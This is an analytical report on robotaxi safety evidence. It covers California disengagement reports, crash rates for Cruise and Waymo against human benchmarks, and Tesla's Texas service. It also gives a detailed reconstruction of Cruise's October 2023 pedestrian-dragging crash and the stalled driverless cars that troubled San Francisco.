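Disengagement rates also depend on where a company tests. Waymo fell out of the top three in 2021, and IDTechEx, a market research firm, links this to the company moving more of its driving into San Francisco, where a safety driver has more reasons per mile to take over than on a wide suburban road. Waymo's fall from 29,945 miles per disengagement to 17,060 is therefore poor evidence that its software got worse.

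Driverless miles complicate the measure further, because there is no safety driver on board to take over. Of the 9.07 million test miles in the year to November 2023, 3.27 million were driverless. Cruise drove 63 percent of those, or about 2.06 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024). A report of no disengagements over such miles means only that, in Cruise's judgment, safety never required anyone to deactivate the system.

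Because the reports left out commercial miles, they also covered less of Waymo's fleet as the fleet grew. Reported test mileage fell to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* attributes the drop mainly to Waymo's shift to commercial service. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) makes clear that the state never intended the reports for ranking companies.

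### Do disengagements predict crashes?

Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether disengagements and crashes are correlated during supervised testing. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews an early study that found a strong correlation between automated miles and crashes, and an average of one crash for every 178 disengagements. The correlation with miles is unsurprising, since cars that drive more have more chances to crash.

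The ratio of crashes to disengagements is too unstable to use for forecasting. From September 2014 to November 2018, companies testing in California recorded 124 crashes and 159,840 disengagements, according to another study that Khan and colleagues review. That is 1,289 disengagements per crash, about seven times as many as in the earlier study. Two companies filed about 147,000 of those disengagements, so their reporting habits largely determine the ratio.

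*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California crash reports to the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and found 41 crashes that involved a disengagement. In 19, the safety driver had taken over as a precaution, and in 16, the disengagement was a response to a reckless road user. None of the 41 disengagements came from a fault in perception, hardware or software. Some of them did not appear in the companies' disengagement reports.

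This is not necessarily good news about the software, since safety drivers may have caught its faults before they caused a crash.

Many crashes in supervised testing also happen without a takeover, so a low disengagement rate doesn't mean such crashes are rare. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes research in which the most typical crash was another vehicle hitting an automated car that had stopped suddenly.

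### Cruise's crashes with and without safety drivers

Crash reports are a better basis for comparison than disengagement reports because companies have less discretion over what counts as a collision. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* supplies most of the figures below, all for San Francisco streets other than freeways. The last row uses Cruise's own count for its first million driverless miles, which it completed in February 2023. The ranges account only for chance.

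| Cars | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 14.9 to 16.2 |
| Supervised cars, four companies, December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.21 million | 145 | 15.7 | 13.3 to 18.5 |
| Waymo driverless, September 2022 to August 2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 | 7.7 to 23.6 |
| Cruise driverless, March 2022 to August 2023 | 0.73 million | 44 | 60.5 | 44 to 81 |
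| Cruise driverless, first million miles | 1 million | 36 | 36 | 25 to 50 |

The two Cruise rates cannot both be right, and the higher one is probably too high. It is based on 0.73 million driverless miles by August 2023, although Cruise had passed a million by February. Chen and Shladover took most of the crashes from federal reports, which cover all driverless operation, but took the mileage from the state's passenger-service programs. Their rate would therefore include crashes from testing outside those programs but not the miles driven in that testing.

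A journalist's count of crashes in the companies' reports supports the same conclusion. It included 102 driverless crashes for Waymo and Cruise together over roughly 6 million miles, most of them slow and apparently the other driver's fault (article republished by Newsio, 2023). At 60.5 crashes per million miles, Cruise alone would have had 102 crashes after 1.7 million miles, and it had almost certainly driven farther than that by then.

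If the lower rate is used, Cruise's driverless cars crashed 2.3 times as often as the supervised cars, with a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 3.3. Waymo's driverless cars crashed 11 percent less often than the supervised cars, but the range runs from 48 percent less often to 55 percent more often.

Cruise's driverless crash rate was more than double the supervised rate, but the supervised rate pools Cruise with Waymo, Zoox and Lyft, and Cruise's test cars may already have crashed more than the others. If Cruise drove its 2022 test mileage in San Francisco in each of the three years, and its test cars crashed at its driverless rate of 36 per million miles, they would have had 93 of the 145 supervised crashes. The other companies would then have had 7.8 per million miles. That gap is wide but possible, so the pooled data are compatible with no change in Cruise's crash rate after it removed the safety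 driver.

The two groups also differed in other ways. Supervised testing included both mature and immature systems, and some of it took place during the pandemic, when traffic was lighter. Driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when they met fewer other road users. The supervised crashes came from state reports, which were required only when there was some damage or injury, whereas the federal order then covered every contact. The supervised count also omits crashes that the safety drivers prevented. Not every takeover worked, since 26 of the 145 crashes happened just after the system had disengaged.

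The gap is also smaller for crashes with a reported injury. Of the 145 supervised crashes, 23 involved one, or 2.5 per million miles. Two of the 44 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars did, or 2.8 per million miles, and that rate is probably overstated because the mileage is probably too low. The range around it, 0.3 to 9.9, is so wide that only a very large change would be detectable. Cruise's excess was therefore in minor crashes, and there was no clear warning sign in its injury record up to August 2023 either.

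On August 17, 2023, a driverless Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on an emergency call in San Francisco. The DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated. One crash barely changes a company's crash rate, but a safety driver who heard the siren and stopped would have prevented this one, and the crash record would not have included it.

Cruise's internal files contained far more than the state reports. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, and three of those caused an injury. In all five, the car tried to avoid the pedestrian. Engineers can use this kind of record, with more than 200 conflicts for every collision, to estimate risk before anyone gets hurt, but they could not use the nine disengagements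 of 2022 that way.

### Cruise's million-mile claims

In April 2023, Cruise compared the 36 collisions from its first million driverless miles with those of human drivers in a comparable environment. It reported that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions overall, 92 percent fewer in which they were the main contributor, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. In the only collision that led to a reported injury, a Cruise car was turning left when an oncoming car drove straight from a turn-only lane at more than 40 miles per hour in a 25 zone. Cruise then recalled its software to make it more defensive. In five other collisions, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user touched a stationary Cruise car.

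The human benchmark came from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute each monitored a fleet, for a total of 5.6 million miles. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that the benchmark was meant to fill gaps in national data, which show where crashes happen but not how far people drive on each type of road, and include only crashes reported to the police.

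The final benchmark was one crash every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million miles. Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* used it to raise the company's claims to 65, 94 and 74 percent fewer crashes.

Cruise left some of the 36 collisions out of those percentages because it thought a human driver would not have reported them. A rate 65 percent below 64.9 is about 23 per million, and so is a rate 54 percent below 50 per million, Cruise's estimate of the human rate when it made the earlier claim. Leaving out such contacts is reasonable in principle, but the benchmark was meant to include minor crashes that people do not report, so the result depends on how closely Cruise's threshold for counting a collision matches the benchmark's.

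The choice of human rate matters even more:

| Human rate in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Cruise with 23 collisions | Cruise with all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmark | 64.9 | 65% lower | 45% lower |
| VTTI fleet alone | 50.5 | 54% lower | 29% lower |
| UMTRI fleet alone | 36.2 | 36% lower | About the same |
| Uber's reports to the state | 15.5 | 48% higher | 2.3 times as high |

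The combined rate is higher than either fleet's rate because a statistical model added crashes that each monitoring system had probably missed. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* states that Cruise developed this model using data from cars that both institutes monitored.

In a simplified version of such a correction, two systems each record ten crashes on the same cars, and five crashes appear on both lists. Each system has recorded half of the other's crashes, so the true total is probably about 20. But if the analysts failed to match three more pairs, the systems share eight crashes, and the estimate should be 12.5. Chen and Shladover suspect an error of this kind. They also object that the researchers were highly confident in a rate for a small part of the city but used a higher rate for the whole city.

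Uber's figure, by contrast, is too low, because drivers don't report every scrape to the company. The true human rate is probably between 15.5 and 64.9, so Cruise could be either much better or clearly worse than human ride-hail drivers. Those drivers are also a high-risk comparison group, since they tend to be younger than other motorists, are more often male and work long hours.

Cruise's claim about injury risk was better supported. The two fleets had 66 crashes above a threshold of about 5 miles per hour, or 11.8 per million miles. Where both systems monitored the same cars, they agreed about these crashes. A rate 74 percent lower implies about three such crashes for Cruise. With so few crashes, the reduction could have been anything from 25 to 95 percent. The claim about fault was weaker, because Cruise assumed that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes.

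### Zoox, Pony.ai and Baidu

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, would be a good test of the disengagement reports. In the year to November 2023, it averaged ten times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Its average had risen more than ninetyfold from the 1,923 miles that EnSilica found in 2019. If the measure has any predictive value, Zoox's driverless cars should crash very little. Edelstein (2026) points out in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* that only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage, so nobody outside Zoox can check.

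In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permit. Through November 2019, Pony.ai's test cars had about one disengagement every 5,000 miles, twice the rate of Waymo's and Cruise's. This is consistent with disengagements predicting driverless crashes, but a single crash two years later is weak evidence. A safety driver would usually steer away from a divider, so in supervised testing the same error could have appeared as a takeover instead of a crash.

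Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis mainly in China, where neither the federal crash order nor California's rules apply. Its test and driverless records therefore cannot be compared in the same way.

### Tesla's service in Texas

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each carrying a company observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). It later removed the observers from some cars. In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026).

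Even taken at face value, 380,000 miles without an event is a small sample. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a rate of up to 7.9 events per million miles. Human drivers would have a 29 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, based on the human benchmark Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. "Notable" is not a category in federal crash reporting, so the statement does not rule out minor collisions.

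Later reports cover the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the two months after its service began. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, while the Cybercab was moving at no more than about 5 miles per hour. Both crashes with reported injuries happened with a test driver on board.

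The injuries occurred in high-speed trials, so speed is a more likely explanation for them than the presence of a test driver. Calculating crash rates with and without a test driver would also require the mileage for each, so these eight crashes don't show which was more dangerous.

Tesla's driverless record may also include some human driving. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical commentary on the federal data, Motorhead (2026) finds that remote operators intervened five times and that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles driven. If remote staff can take control of a car, they do part of a safety driver's job, and the crash rate again measures the software and a human together.

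Redaction makes Tesla's crashes harder to assess. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records of the company's driver-assistance systems, which are separate from its robotaxi service. At least one recent robotaxi narrative is public. In September 2026, a Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour, and one rider reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The federal form lists this as a collision with a fixed object, so without the narrative a reader could not have distinguished it from a car hitting a pole.

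## Could testing with safety drivers have revealed how Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian?

More supervised miles would probably not have revealed the failure, because it was rare and a safety driver would normally have cut it short. But engineers could have looked for it by analyzing how the software chose its response to a collision, or by staging collisions with dummies.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the crash. Cruise (2024) made both reports public in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports' timelines and criticizes the car's design.

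Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and Cruise blacked out large parts of the analysis before releasing it. Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that even the number of cameras is missing, and that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. The timings come from the car's sensors and video, so they are more reliable than Exponent's judgments about what a human driver would have done.

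### What happened on October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in downtown San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars drove across Market Street. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

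The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
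| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software finds a mismatch between the wheels and orders a stop | Not given |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

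The dragging lasted about seven seconds and could have lasted longer. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or one full block. This car stopped early because its left rear wheel had turned a different distance from the other three. In notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Luu explains that a wheel was spinning on the woman's leg and the software treated the difference as a failed wheel-speed sensor.

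A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, so it stopped the car without recognizing that anyone was underneath.

### What the software got wrong

Exponent found no malfunction in the sensors, brakes, computers or software that could have contributed. The car behaved as Cruise had designed it to after a side impact. Koopman treats the crash as a functional insufficiency, in which every part works as built but the design cannot handle the situation.

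The software did not anticipate the collision in the next lane. It had detected the woman 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and it tracked her correctly until after the Nissan hit her. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other and she might end up in the Cruise car's lane.

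Exponent calculates that the car would have stopped before hitting the pedestrian if the software had ordered full braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so software that waited for her to appear there would have had no time to recognize her. Software that reacted to the Nissan's collision with her would have had about 2.1 seconds. Exponent still writes that contact "may not have been avoidable" even with such a reaction, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. It adds that braking slightly too late could still have made the impact less severe.

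Koopman also criticizes the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers to reduce speed when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have been farther back when the Nissan threw her into its path.

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her. It recognized her only intermittently after that, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because the software had detected an unidentified object in the road ahead. According to Exponent, the error in her tracked position affected what the car did after hitting her, but the failure to recognize her as a pedestrian did not, because the software treated any object that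 was not a vehicle as a possible person.

The software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, how severe the impact was and which side of the car it was on. It estimated the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. This error was the root cause of the dragging, because the car then pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

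A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, next to a bike lane, where the software was trying to stop. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the location and drove on. With a correct map, the car might have stayed put despite getting the side of the impact wrong. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Koopman replies that mapping errors are inevitable, so any such system has to cope with them.

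The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, without waiting for remote assistance. Accounts differ on when the remote staff connected. One assistant recalled seeing the woman on the hood and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Koopman therefore concludes that they connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was dragging her. But according to Luu's notes, Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before the remote staff connected. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote staff saw.

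Koopman argues that after the collision the car should have waited briefly for a remote assistant to look. Cruise was under pressure to keep its stopped cars from blocking traffic, but it counted 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, so this rule would have made its cars wait only about once every 28,000 miles. Michigan Public (2023) cites a New York Times report that remote staff were already intervening every 2.5 to 5 miles.

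### How would a supervised test have recorded it?

A safety driver in the Cruise car would probably have either braked in time to avoid hitting the woman or kept the car from moving again after it hit her.

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. Even the shortest total, 3.1 seconds, is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts.

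That comparison is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. By Exponent's stopping calculation, a driver had to start braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact, which the quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have managed. A safety driver who reacted earlier, to the woman being stranded in the next lane, would have had about 3.9 seconds. Koopman thinks a safety driver could have acted that early, and Exponent accepts that some drivers would have braked when they saw the Nissan hit her.

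A successful takeover by a safety driver would have left little public record. Cruise might have reported it as a disengagement caused by another driver, like most of the disengagements it reported for 2022. It might also not have reported it at all, since it listed no disengagements for the year that included the crash.

Cruise could have learned more by replaying the takeover in simulation. The Nissan would have thrown the woman into the lane whatever the Cruise car did, so her recorded movements would have been realistic up to the moment of contact. The simulation would probably have predicted a collision. But it would have revealed the dragging only if it had run for another two seconds and modeled how she lay under the car and how much of her the lidar could detect.

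If the car had still hit her even with a safety driver aboard, the driver would have had 1.83 seconds before it moved again. Exponent gives 1.1 to 1.6 seconds as a typical reaction time for a hazard that a driver expects, and the safety driver would already have seen the woman fall in front of the car. An attentive driver would have been braking before the pullover began. One who took three seconds to brake would have let the car drag her for just over one second instead of seven. Only a badly distracted safety driver, like the one in Tempe, would have been likely to let it drag her for the full seven seconds.

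If a safety driver had taken over before the car pulled over, the crash report would have described another vehicle throwing a pedestrian in front of a test car. It would not have shown that the software was about to attempt a dangerous pullover. But the software mislabeled the frontal collision as a side impact before a safety driver could have taken over, so Cruise's internal log could still have contained the error. An engineer could have found it by comparing the log with the video, but only if supervised cars ran the same collision software.

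### Was the pullover active in supervised cars?

The recall documents do not settle this. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists the defective part as the collision detection subsystem in the company's "driverless software". The report covers 950 units produced between October 26, 2021, and October 26, 2023, which Cruise identified from its software release records.

The same report says that Cruise had already installed the corrected software in its supervised test fleet, which was still operating. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the version on the federal form, repeats this. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), says that all the supervised test vehicles received the update.

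The supervised cars probably had the collision subsystem, since correcting it would be pointless in cars without it. The size of the recall also suggests they had it, because Fortune (2023) reports that the 950 recalled cars were Cruise's entire fleet, part of which ran with safety drivers.

Some supervised cars may not have had the subsystem before the crash. Cruise may have installed the update in those cars simply to test it, so the update does not show what software they were running earlier. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it wrote that the 950 vehicles had been operating with "a driverless version" of the software, which suggests that Cruise also had another version. Even if every supervised car had the subsystem, Cruise could have prevented it from moving the car after a collision while a safety driver was on board.

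The pullover may have been active in supervised cars, but no public document confirms this. If it was switched off, supervised driving could not have revealed the failure, however many miles the cars drove. If it was on, the failure could have occurred in testing, but a safety driver would usually have interrupted it.

Cruise had some records of how its cars behaved after collisions. It gave NHTSA 2,759 reports that concerned either avoiding pedestrians or the software's general behavior after a collision, and 34 of them involved crashes. According to the recall report, Cruise's cars pulled over after a collision "in many cases". Pulling over was therefore an ordinary response that Cruise's engineers could have studied before October 2023. NHTSA's summary does not specify how many of the 34 crashes ended in a pullover or had a safety driver on board.

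### How many miles would it have taken?

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out how often the problem might recur. It estimated that the subsystem would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise later clarified that this estimate was for the software before the update. The recall report does not explain the calculation.

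At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 percent, even if nobody intervenes. The five-million-mile figure comes from Cruise, which described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Quinn Emanuel describes these as miles of "total driving", but GM Authority (2024) describes them as driverless miles, which fits the other records better. Cruise (2022) had already reported nearly five million total miles by December 2022, and its cars drove another 2.6 million test miles in California over the following year.

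Cruise's supervised mileage was about the same, at about five million miles by the time of the crash, not counting supervised tests in other states during 2023. Of the nearly five million miles Cruise's cars had driven by December 2022, more than 600,000 were driverless, which leaves at most 4.4 million with a safety driver. State figures reported by The Robot Report add 584,000 supervised miles in California in the year to November 2023.

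However, most of those miles came before the recalled software existed. Cruise's supervised cars drove only about 1.45 million miles in California in the two reporting years after October 2021, based on the figure above and the 863,111 miles EnSilica gives for 2022. Cruise had about two million test miles when it first removed the safety driver in late 2020, according to AARP.

| Cruise's test miles | Approximate distance | Chance at one per 10 million miles | Chance at one per 100 million miles |
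|---|---|---|---|
| Before it first removed the safety driver | 2 million | 18% | 2% |
| All supervised miles by the time of the crash | 5 million | 39% | 5% |
| Supervised miles in California while the recalled software was in use | 1.45 million | 13% | 1.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to the pullover, because a test can reveal a flaw only in software the car is running. Even its figures hold only if every supervised car had the pullover switched on and no safety driver intervened. If safety drivers had prevented nine out of ten such events, the chances would fall to about 1.4 and 0.14 percent.

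Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without any intervention to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. That would have taken 35 to 350 years at the pace of its supervised testing in California in 2022.

The real rate could be outside Cruise's range. One event in about five million driverless miles is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million. If the failure occurred about once every million miles, five million miles without intervention would almost certainly have revealed it. Cruise based its estimate on more than this single event, but outsiders cannot check it.

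Even if the estimate is right, the failure was too common to ignore in a large fleet. At that rate, a similar flaw would cause between three and 27 such collisions over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles.

### Could engineers have found it another way?

Fault analysis starts with an outcome that must not happen and works backward through the design to find what could cause it. Here the outcome is a car that drives off with a person underneath. Cruise's software would move the car after a collision if it classified the impact as a side impact. That classification depended on the object's tracked position, which depended on lidar that could not detect a person low down and close to the bumper. Because each step follows from the design, an analyst could have identified the danger without any test driving.

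The analyst also could have asked what a car should do after running someone over without imagining the extraordinary crash with the Nissan that put the woman in front of Cruise's car. Koopman quotes Cruise employees who argued afterward that nobody could reasonably have expected a pedestrian to flip over a neighboring car and land in front of theirs. But the recall report describes the problem more broadly, as one that could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. A cyclist who has fallen or a person who has tripped could be in the same position.

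Cruise told the California Public Utilities Commission in 2022 that it had tested extensively on closed courses and in simulation. The public record does not show whether those tests included collisions with people lying in the road. Quinn Emanuel did not examine the company's safety processes, and Exponent did not review its overall safety systems, so neither report shows whether Cruise had analyzed this danger before the crash.

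A staged collision with a dummy could have exposed the flaw, but a single test might have missed it. If the dummy had been lying on its back in the middle of the lane, the software might have correctly detected a frontal impact and kept the car stopped. Engineers would have had to test different positions, including one with a leg sticking out to one side.

The test lane would also have mattered. If the car was already in the outermost lane and its map was correct, the software might have accepted that location even after misclassifying the impact. In that case, the car would have stayed still and appeared to pass. To catch the error, engineers would have had to run the test in an inner lane as well, or check the classification in the log rather than just watch the car.

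Simulation could have covered many more positions and speeds, if it realistically reproduced what the lidar would detect. After the crash, Cruise needed only a month to analyze the problem and develop an update that, by its account, would have kept the car stationary on October 2. This suggests the flaw was not especially hard to find or correct, although by then the engineers knew what to look for.

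Ordinary supervised driving could have helped reveal the other failures, because they did not depend on a collision. Engineers could have searched the logs for moments when two other road users were about to hit each other near the test car, and checked whether the software slowed down. They could also have looked for nearby pedestrians who suddenly disappeared from tracking. Cruise could have found the mapping error by simulating a pullover on each street or comparing the lane labels with the real road. A safety driver taking over would not have hidden these failures, but Cruise could not have found them just by counting disengagements and crashes.

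### Did Cruise remove the safety driver too early?

In its account, Cruise emphasizes the hit-and-run driver who started the sequence and calls its car's first impact unavoidable. The day after the crash, engineers asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it could better detect pedestrians close to or underneath its cars. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

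The evidence supports part of this account. The Nissan's driver hit the woman first and fled, and few people driving the Cruise car would have avoided her. Smith objects that the usual summary, that a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, leaves out the human driver. Cruise's estimate also implies that the failure was rare. But none of this excuses the car's second movement. Exponent itself concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

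Koopman argues that Cruise removed the safety driver too early, more for business and publicity reasons than for safety. He points out that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. He also sees Cruise's earlier interference with emergency crews as a warning that its cars were not ready.

He is probably right that a safety driver would have prevented the dragging, and even a driver who reacted slowly would have shortened it considerably. But more time with safety drivers would not necessarily have made the car ready to drive without them. They would have protected this pedestrian but left the flaw in the software, and Cruise could have removed the drivers millions of miles later without discovering the flaw.

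The stronger argument that driverless service began too early concerns the car's design. Cruise allowed an empty car to move immediately after hitting what might be a person, without first establishing where that person was. A review before driverless service could have required the car to wait for remote assistance, or required proof that it could detect someone underneath. Either requirement would have addressed the danger directly, regardless of how many miles the car had been tested.

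Michigan Public also cites a report by The Intercept that Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting children, according to internal documents. That difficulty does not explain this crash, because the software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. The report may still support Koopman's general view of the company's readiness.

### Disclosure and the end of the service

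By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. It left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA and included it only in the third, a month after the crash. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of what the company had failed to disclose. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators, but Smith concludes that Cruise did at some point intentionally mislead the public. Vogt left in November, the company cut 24 percent of its workforce in December, and it had stopped operating by the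 time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. Koopman considers the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

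## Which failures appeared because nobody was in the car to move it?

When the software in a test car cannot decide what to do, the safety driver usually takes over and drives on within seconds. The log records one disengagement, and drivers behind may not notice. An empty car in the same situation stays put until the software finds a way forward, a remote assistant helps, or a crew arrives. *Now, the cars are breaking road rules and causing traffic mayhem* (Guzman, 2023) describes a Cruise car that stopped in the middle of a San Francisco intersection in January 2023 for no apparent reason. Drivers honked and steered around it, and people on the sidewalk noticed that nobody was inside.

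Such a stop rarely causes a collision, so it seldom appears in crash data. A disengagement count may include it, but would treat it the same whether the car would have blocked the road for ten seconds or an hour. Suppose safety drivers move a confused car 100 times. Without them, remote assistants would have resolved 90 of the stops in 20 seconds each, and a crew would have needed 14 minutes for each of the other ten. The cars would have blocked the road for 170 minutes in total, and ten of the 100 disengagements would account for 140 of those minutes.

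### Complaints in San Francisco

Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, people called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in San Francisco, or about three a week. Most involved Cruise, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which summarizes the city's protest against Cruise's expansion. The city objected that the stops were concentrated on busy downtown streets, transit routes and intersections. Cruise cars had blocked buses and light rail vehicles, and one had obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency.

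By August 2023 the city had almost 600 reports of incidents with driverless cars, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). That total includes erratic driving and illegal maneuvers as well as stops, and the city believed it was a fraction of the real number. Recorded incidents lasted from minutes to hours. The monthly count rose during 2023, but the companies were also expanding, so the rise does not show that each car was getting worse.

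The fire department had written 55 reports of interference that year by August 7. Mission Local (2023) found that most dated from May or later, and that in June the department renamed its "Unusual Occurrence" form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Some cars stopped in front of fire stations, so dispatchers had to send crews from farther away. Others blocked streets, and fire engines had to back out or go around the block. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the state commission that a fire can double in size in a minute.

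### What the companies counted

Cruise and Waymo gave their own figures at the same hearing, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Status Conference* (2023).

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2023 | January 1 to July 18 | January 1 to June 30 |
| Stops counted | Unexpected stops that needed a field crew | Stops during public rides, in places other road users would not expect, that needed a crew or first responders |
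| Number | 177 | 58 |
| Time to resolve | About 14 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Trend per mile | One every 11,500 miles overall, one every 30,000 in June | 80 percent lower in June than earlier in the year |

The two counts are not comparable because Waymo left out trips without a public rider. Only 26 of Cruise's 177 stops happened with a passenger on board. Cruise reported these as one every 79,000 miles, which implies a total of about 2.05 million miles (26 × 79,000), so it had counted all its driverless miles, including those driven empty.

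Cruise's supervised testing had given little hint of these stops. Cruise reported nine disengagements for its test cars in 2022. Over the same distance, driverless cars that needed a crew every 11,500 miles would have needed one about 75 times.

The causes of the retrievals explain much of the gap. Cruise attributed 54 percent of them to product problems, such as faults with doors, windows and tablets, and 22 percent to people interfering with the car, such as by slashing its tires. In another 17 percent, remote staff had told the car to stop too soon, and in 7 percent the car had lost service from Cruise's internal systems. A safety driver could have closed a door without the state counting it as a disengagement. In about a quarter of the retrievals, the crew only had to clear away something such as debris and didn't touch the car.

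Cruise found only two retrievals that involved first responders, and Waymo found four cases in which first responders were present. The city replied that none of the incidents it had recently discussed with the companies fit either company's category. Neither count includes a car that blocks a fire engine for three minutes and then drives off, because no crew retrieved it.

Cruise searched more broadly and found 168,000 encounters with emergency scenes in the same period. Remote assistants had to help in 1 to 2 percent of them, or 8 to 17 times a day, and resolved all but 17 cases. The fire department's 55 reports could easily be among those thousands of smaller delays. Cruise did not say how long the delays lasted.

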